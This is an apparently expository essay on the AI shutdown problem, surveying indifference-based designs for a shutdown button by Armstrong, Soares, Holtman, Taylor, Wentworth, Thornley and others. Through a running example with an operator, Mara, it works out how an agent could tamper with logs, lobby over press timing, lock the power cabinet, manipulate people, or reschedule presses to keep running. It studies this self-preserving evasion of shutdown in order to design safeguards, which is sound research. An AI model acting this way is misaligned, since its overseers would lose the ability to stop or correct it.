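Armstrong, who introduced the idea in 2010, first considered making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. He rejected this because "the button would never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and because giving a very intelligent system false beliefs could have unpredictable results. He changed its values instead. In his design, the button sends a signal along a wire, where a random physical event either lets the signal through or blocks it. The AI values each world where the signal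 gets through exactly as much as the otherwise identical world where the event blocks it.

This event either happens at a particular time or doesn't happen, and defining it doesn't require a theory of Mara's mind. The designer makes a block extremely unlikely, so that shutdown works in practice. Armstrong notes that the chance could be zero, but that this might interfere with the AI's reasoning about what would otherwise have happened. He also warns that an indifferent AI has no motive to protect the button and might dismantle it for raw materials.

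Soares and colleagues apply the same idea to the agent's observation that somebody has pressed the button. After a press, the agent receives the value of shutting down plus a compensation that depends on its earlier act:

compensation = E[normal value | no press; act] − E[shutdown value | press; act]

E means expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". If an ordinary evening is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 3, the compensation is 7. The agent then expects 10 whether or not Mara presses. If deleting log entries lowers the value by 1, the agent would expect 9 in both cases, so it leaves the log alone.

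Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent ranks its earlier acts only by E[normal value | no press; act]. It therefore behaves as though nobody will press the button, even if it believes that somebody will. One bad effect is that if the agent starts 20 helper programs, it won't spend even a second on each to make sure that the program also stops when Mara presses the button. That second has no value in an evening without a press.

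In the other bad effect, the agent builds the tiny arm that presses the button when a coin comes up tails. Say heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails nothing. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected value given no press is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so its expected value given no press is 10. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it lets the agent infer heads from the absence of a press. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, and leave the details to later work.

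### When a press is almost certain

A fully predictive model can also make the compensation undefined. Suppose the model is deterministic and the log shows 14 errors, so the probability of a press is 1. To find the expected value given no press, the agent adds up the values of all histories without a press, each weighted by its probability, and divides by their total probability. The sum and the total probability are both zero, so the expected value is undefined, and therefore so is the compensation.

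*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a simulation in which this problem arises. The agent runs a car factory and, like a small version of the agent in Mara's office, predicts the future by running a copy of the simulated world's physics. It earns 2 for each petrol car built before people press a button, −2 for each one built after, and 1 for each electric car at any time. People will press the button at the end of the sixth time step unless the agent builds nine cars instead of ten and uses the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

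Because the agent often knew for certain that a press was coming, the formula of Soares and colleagues was undefined. Holtman tried replacing the undefined value with zero, but the agent then lobbied to delay the press. He argues that no other constant would restore the balance. He then dropped both "given that" clauses from the formula. This worked better, but when lobbying was powerful enough, the agent lobbied for an *earlier* press. The formula gave it a bonus of 36 for the nine petrol cars it had just built, because they were worth 18 by the old values and −18 by the new ones.

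An agent whose forecast falls slightly short of certainty can always do the division, but the answer may be useless. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An ordinary evening without a press is worth 10, and a press is worth 3. There is a 0.09% chance that the power fails before Mara reaches the button, in which case nobody presses it, and the agent loses unsaved work. That outcome is worth 2. The model gives a press a probability of 99.9%, so the remaining 0.1% is nine parts power failure and one part ordinary evening:

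E[normal value | no press] = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8

The compensation is 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, but the designer expected 7. The agent now expects only 2.8 from leaving the log alone. If it deletes five entries, which lowers its payoff by 1, Mara will almost certainly not press the button on an ordinary evening, and the value given no press is about 9. The agent therefore deletes the entries.

Once the agent has chosen an act, the formula still makes it indifferent between a press and no press. But the formula no longer removes the agent's reason to choose an act that prevents the press. The next table varies the forecast and keeps the chance of a power failure at 0.09%, except in the last row, where the press is certain and the chance of a power failure is therefore zero.

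| Chance of a press if the agent leaves the log alone | Value given no press | Compensation | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.99 | 6.99 | leaves the log alone |
| 97% | 9.76 | 6.76 | leaves the log alone |
| 99.9% | 2.80 | −0.20 | deletes entries |
| 100% | undefined | undefined | undefined |

With these numbers, the agent starts to tamper when the forecast passes about 99.3%. The less likely Mara is to leave the button alone, the more likely it is that a missing press means something has gone wrong. So a safeguard that works with a rough model of her can fail when the agent gets a better one. The designer could patch this case by using the value given no press *and* no power failure, which is 10 again. But Mara might also faint, or a fire alarm might clear the building, and no list of exceptions helps when the forecast reaches 100%.

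Holtman's own solution avoids the division. When people press the button, his agent calculates what it would earn from that moment on if it kept its old values, subtracts what it will earn with the new ones, and receives the difference. This calculation requires assuming only that the agent's values did not change, not that people chose differently. In the simulation, this agent never lobbied, however powerful lobbying was. It would still build the arm if doing so took no resources and the bet was worth taking, so Holtman's remedy is to make sure that such arms take a lot of resources to build.

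Critics disagree about whether his agent would build successors that resist shutdown. In the discussion of *A shutdown problem proposal*, one writer who had spent about an hour on the paper expected it to, because before the button is pressed the agent plans as though it will keep its old goal indefinitely. Another pointed out that the simulated agent doesn't build such a successor when it has the chance.

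### Setting the button instead of learning about it

To reason from "given that Mara doesn't press", the agent supposes it has *learned* this and works out what must have happened. It can instead intervene on the model, setting the button to "up" and leaving everything before 17:00 as it was, without asking why the button is up. Lewis's account of counterfactuals works in much the same way. If Mara had acted otherwise, the past would have been the same until a tiny miracle just before she acted.

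Jessica Taylor examined this repair in 2016, in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. She imagines a hidden mechanism controlled by a die roll. Very rarely it jams the button so that nobody can press it, and equally rarely it pushes the button down by itself. The rest of the time it does nothing. The agent cares only about the two rare cases, pursuing its normal goal when the button jams and the shutdown goal when the button goes down by itself. If it cares about them equally, it maximizes

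½ × E[normal value | do(no press)] + ½ × E[shutdown value | do(press)]

In both rare cases, pushing the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to push it or to keep Mara from pushing it.

The illustration now gives the right result. If the agent leaves the log alone, the value is 0.9991 × 10 + 0.0009 × 2, or about 9.99, with the button set to "up" and 3 with it set to "down". Deleting entries lowers each value by 1, whether the forecast is 50%, 99.9% or 100%.

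Carey and Everitt call this *causal indifference* and prove a related guarantee for it. Unlike their guarantee for utility indifference, it doesn't assume that every instruction the human might give has some chance of occurring. Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to make its helper programs stoppable, because half of its objective concerns what happens after a press. Both guarantees assume that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant, but it may not.

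Taylor's title refers to two other problems, one of which is that the agent makes bad bets. It plans as though the button's position were independent of whether Mara pushes it, so anyone with ordinary beliefs could win money from it by betting that the button will go down when she pushes it.

The other problem is more dangerous. If the button jams, Mara pushes it, sees that nothing has happened and tries something else. Taylor's example is bombs, but Mara would probably pull out the power cable. That would interfere with the agent's normal goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by locking the power cabinet in advance or manipulating her. Taylor thought both problems arise because the agent ignores nearly all the situations it will actually face, and she wasn't sure whether any form of indifference could avoid this.

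### Button, hand or decision?

Intervening on the power cable comes too late. By the time the button fails, Mara has already decided to stop the agent, and she can still act on that decision in other ways. Intervening on her hand has the same problem. If her hand stays on the desk when she means to press the button, she will be frightened, and she can still ask her colleague to press it.

If the agent's model sets Mara's *decision* to "leave it running", she won't look for another way to stop it. This removes the agent's reason to lock the cabinet, but the agent now has to know what to change, because many different brain states would count as deciding to leave it running, and she would act differently afterwards depending on which one the model picks. If the model changes only what she believes about the log, she goes home content. If it changes how much she cares about errors, she may leave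 other faulty agents running too. If it changes only her final resolve, she may be puzzled by her own behavior and press the button a minute later. A designer who intervenes on the button doesn't face this choice, because a button has only two positions.

*Stop button towards a causal solution* discusses a proposal of this kind, to train an AI in a model where an intervention determines whether people want to stop it. Since nothing the AI does in training can change what they want, it shouldn't learn to manipulate them. A critic asked what happens after training, when people want to stop the AI for ordinary reasons, such as seeing it prepare to do something terrible. The AI might reason that only wishes produced by an intervention count, and lock the doors to keep people from stopping it.

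The proposer answered that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so an AI trained to let people stop it when an intervention makes them want to would also let them when they already want to. An AI that locked the doors would have scored badly in training. The critic replied that a capable AI would notice that there was no intervention, and that it had never trained in that situation. The proposer is right about what the supposition means, but I think the critic is right to worry about how the AI would behave, because an agent with a fully predictive model of people could tell quite easily that their wishes had ordinary causes.

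Predictions also complicate interventions. Suppose a backup system has its own model of Mara, and at 16:00 it starts moving the agent's files to another machine because it predicts that she will press the shutdown button. If the agent's intervention sets only the real button to "up" at 17:00, the agent has to plan for an evening in which it keeps running without its files. The discussion of *A shutdown problem proposal* suggests also intervening on every simulated copy of the button, as in functional decision theory. The agent would then have to find every system that contains a forecast of Mara, including itself.

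### The right number of presses on the wrong days

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A shutdown problem proposal* builds an agent out of two parts, each with a veto. One part pursues the normal goal and plans as though the shutdown button will stay up, while the other pursues shutdown and plans as though the button will go down. Neither part has a reason to press or block the button, and both have a reason to get an accurate reading of its position, since each expects the reading to match its own assumption. The two parts also no longer have a use for the tiny arm, because neither believes that a mechanism could move the button.

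Like Taylor's proposal, this one leads the agent to make bad bets. Wentworth and Lorell consider adding a third part that bets using the original, accurate model, but they don't know whether this would give the agent an interest in the button again. The agent also needs a default action for when one part uses its veto. If the default is to do nothing, and that satisfies the shutdown part, the shutdown part will veto everything.

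One commenter thought the main remaining problems were ontology and the difficulty of building an agent that doesn't override false beliefs its designers have given it. Both problems apply especially to an agent that can predict Mara. It must find the button, or her decision, among the particles in its model, and half of the agent must then plan for an evening that is impossible according to the same model.

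Wentworth describes a different limit in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. A designer wants the agent to spend resources on improvements while the button is up, but never on moving the button. Suppose A1 and A2 are two outcomes without a press, A2 is the better one, and B is an outcome with a press. The agent should spend resources to get from A1 to A2, but not to get from either of them to B, or back. It can't value both A1 and A2 the same as B, because then it would value them the same as each other. Its preferences must therefore rank some pairs of outcomes and have no ranking at all for others.

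An agent with such a gap might still tamper with the button, as long as it causes as many presses as it prevents. Say Mara sees 50 bad logs and 50 good ones in 100 days, and half the days of each kind are busy. Without interference, she presses the button on the 50 days with bad logs. The agent would rather run on busy days, so it prevents a press on the 25 busy days with bad logs and causes one on the 25 quiet days with good logs. The button is still pressed on 50 days, but these are now exactly the quiet days, whatever Mara reads in the log. One commenter asked why this would matter if the overall chance stayed the same, and another answered that the button is meant to let people choose *when* the agent stops. A condition that fixes only how often the operator decides to shut the agent down therefore isn't enough to keep her in control.

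Thornley replied in the same discussion that his own design would prevent such trades. It trains the agent to compare two actions separately for each possible shutdown time, and to reject an action that does worse for some of those times and better for none. Suppose blocking the button costs the agent a little effort at 16:00. Blocking then leaves it worse off whether shutdown comes at 17:00 or 18:00. Blocking also makes the later time more likely, but the agent ignores that, so it leaves the button alone.

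This comparison also requires the agent to value shutdowns that its model may rule out. Thornley's defense relies partly on the principle that an agent should give probability zero only to contradictions. An agent that fully trusted a deterministic model of Mara would violate that principle with every forecast. The agent could keep a little doubt about the model, but its idea of a shutdown at 18:00 would then depend on how it imagined the model going wrong, much as the value of "no press" depended on power failures.

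Two recent papers propose changing the agent's preferences more directly. Thorstad compares a shutdown request to telling his dog to drop something disgusting it has picked up. The dog would rather eat it but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop *when asked*, and such an agent wouldn't need compensation at the moment of the request. It might still try to avoid being asked, just as the dog might run away. Thorstad also argues that many technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce an agent's performance, and Taylor's bad bets are a small example of this.

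Nayebi objects that indifference methods don't make an agent honest or ensure that the agents it builds will also stop. His own design defines a working switch physically. The switch works in a given state of the world if the agent would end up off after waiting for the human and receiving the reply "off". Since the human's reply is an input to the model, the agent can work out what would follow from a reply that Mara is certain not to give without dividing by that reply's probability, which is zero.

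Taken literally, Nayebi's formula penalizes any change in the chance that the switch works, so an agent would lose value by repairing a broken switch. His definition also takes the reply as given, so the designer still has to tell the agent which physical events count as Mara saying "off", and whether a bump of her elbow is one of them.
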